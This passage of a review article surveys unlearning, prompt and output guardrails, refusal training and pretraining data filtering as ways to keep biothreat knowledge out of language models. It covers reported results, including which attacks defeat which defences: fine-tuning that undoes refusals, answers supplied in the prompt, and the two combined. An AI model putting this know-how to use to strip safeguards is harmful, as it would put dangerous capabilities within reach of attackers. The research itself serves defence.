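Unlearning may even make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities might fail to detect and avoid them. They argue for controlling who has access to this knowledge, because both attackers and the professionals who defend computer systems need it.

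These arguments are strong reasons not to rely on unlearning alone. They are weaker against the more modest aim of making an attack slower or making it require more expertise. Barez and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, though experiments can at least partly show how easily a model can rebuild forgotten knowledge.

### The case for narrower models

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper by Barez and colleagues, has also argued for narrowing models' knowledge. Casper's post on the forum LessWrong, *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), proposed that a model used in high-stakes settings should have only the knowledge its task requires. Developers can't test for failures that nobody has thought of, but removing an ability from a model prevents its misuse even in situations nobody foresaw.

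Casper described two ways to limit a model's abilities. Active scoping removes abilities that have been listed as dangerous, as most unlearning does. Passive scoping keeps the abilities needed for the task and lets the model lose everything else. It doesn't require a complete list of dangers, but it gives up much of what makes a general-purpose model valuable. Casper conceded that a model trained only on carefully chosen data might not be capable enough for many uses, and that it might still learn dangerous things from harmless text.

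The post also sets out strict tests. A model that has lost its knowledge of bioterrorism should fail questions about it in rarely used languages, under jailbreak prompts and after fine-tuning on a small amount of data. Showing it related research papers should not make it useful to an attacker. A probe of its activations should not reveal whether a procedure for making a weapon would work. The model should still pass a school biology exam. Deeb and Roger showed that RMU fails at least the fine-tuning test.

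In the comments, a reader called aog objected that a model could learn to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons from ordinary textbooks. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea replied that removing the explicitly dangerous documents could still help, because the model might then have to reason its way to the answer in writing, where a monitor could notice it. Incomplete forgetting could plausibly help in this way, but only if someone is monitoring the model.

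### Prompts, filters and refusals

Casper also wanted any method to do better than telling a model to pretend it doesn't know something. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues tried this in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), using models that are now old. They told each model to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books, then scored it on Eldan and Russinovich's 300 prompts.

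The instruction halved the familiarity score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a smaller reduction than 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning had achieved. With the instruction, the 13-billion-parameter version did better than those 20 steps, and GPT-4 beat every Llama 2 model, including the fully fine-tuned one. Larger models seem to follow such an instruction better, although comparing a prompted GPT-4 with a fine-tuned 7B model is weak evidence about which method is better. The instruction also lowered the 7B model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday reasoning, from 0.577 to 0.189, which is below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Full fine-tuning had barely lowered it.

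On TOFU, the instruction didn't change the answers at all, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the output instead. They asked a second model whether each answer contained information about any of the 20 invented authors to be forgotten. With GPT-4 as the filter, the system withheld 92.2 per cent of the forbidden answers and still answered 99.5 per cent of the other questions correctly. With the basic Llama 2 7B, it withheld about as many forbidden answers but answered only 21.2 per cent of the other questions correctly.

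A filter works only while a company runs the model on its own servers. Thaker and colleagues argue that a filter and fine-tuning could then protect private data equally well, because users see only the output. If the company has already released the original weights, neither approach helps, because it can't recall the copies.

Refusal training changes the weights, but outsiders can easily reverse it. Casper's post cites several studies from 2023 that undid the safety training of leading models by fine-tuning them, in one case with as few as ten examples. *ConceptGuard* (2026) suggests trying unlearning, which aims to remove the ability itself, partly because adversarial prompts can get past refusals. It calls unlearning "a candidate, not a settled solution" and adds that current methods may only hide the ability.

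| Approach | Can developers add it to a finished model? | What can someone with the weights do? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Yes | Delete the instruction |
| Output filter | Yes | Run the model without it |
| Refusal training | Yes | Undo it with brief fine-tuning |
| Unlearning | Yes | Usually recover much of the knowledge by fine-tuning |
| Filtering the pretraining data | No | Teach the model the missing material |

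### Leaving the material out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the last approach in the table. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some without text related to biological threats. To build the filters, they had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 biology papers. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In another version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96 per cent. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

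The team tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. They had found that a program could score 46 per cent just by choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

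This result bears on the argument that models can rebuild dangerous knowledge. The filter left more than 90 per cent of the documents in place, but the models did not work out the missing facts from them. A more capable model might do so. O'Brien and colleagues were not working with strong models, since they stopped training the unfiltered one once it answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

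O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. The models substantially resisted this, whereas attackers had typically undone earlier defences within several hundred steps. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

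Filtering was clearly weak when the prompt contained the answer. The team tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts, including the relevant abstract in each prompt. The table shows which defences worked.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biothreat text | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
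| Both attacks together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Filtered models could therefore still use dangerous information that a search tool found. A company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this by offering everyone a filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet falsify the biology papers and added the falsified versions to the final stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. The team suspects that the false papers taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, and that documents falsified one at a time did not give the models a coherent set of false beliefs.

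Later work tries to make filtering more precise or harder to reverse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents and dropping the whole document wastes good text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers the unwanted knowledge into designated weights during training. When the target was Wikipedia's biology articles, this balanced forgetting and retention better than filtering did, but made training less efficient. *DETER* (November 2026) filters the data and also suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining. At every model size tested, it was substantially harder for attackers to teach the model the subject by fine-tuning than after filtering alone or RMU, and other abilities suffered only limited damage.

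These results may not hold for the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an encouraging study in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger language models than in smaller ones. But the largest model in that study had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have.

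All these methods require the developer to choose the target before or during pretraining, so they can't be used for deletion requests that arrive after a model's release. *ConceptGuard* also notes that filtering out a subject with both harmful and beneficial uses removes the beneficial ones too. Unlearning is therefore still useful for later corrections, even though it is easier to reverse than these methods.

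### What developers report

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, from January 2026, states that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a released model that declines to answer a dangerous question lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse.
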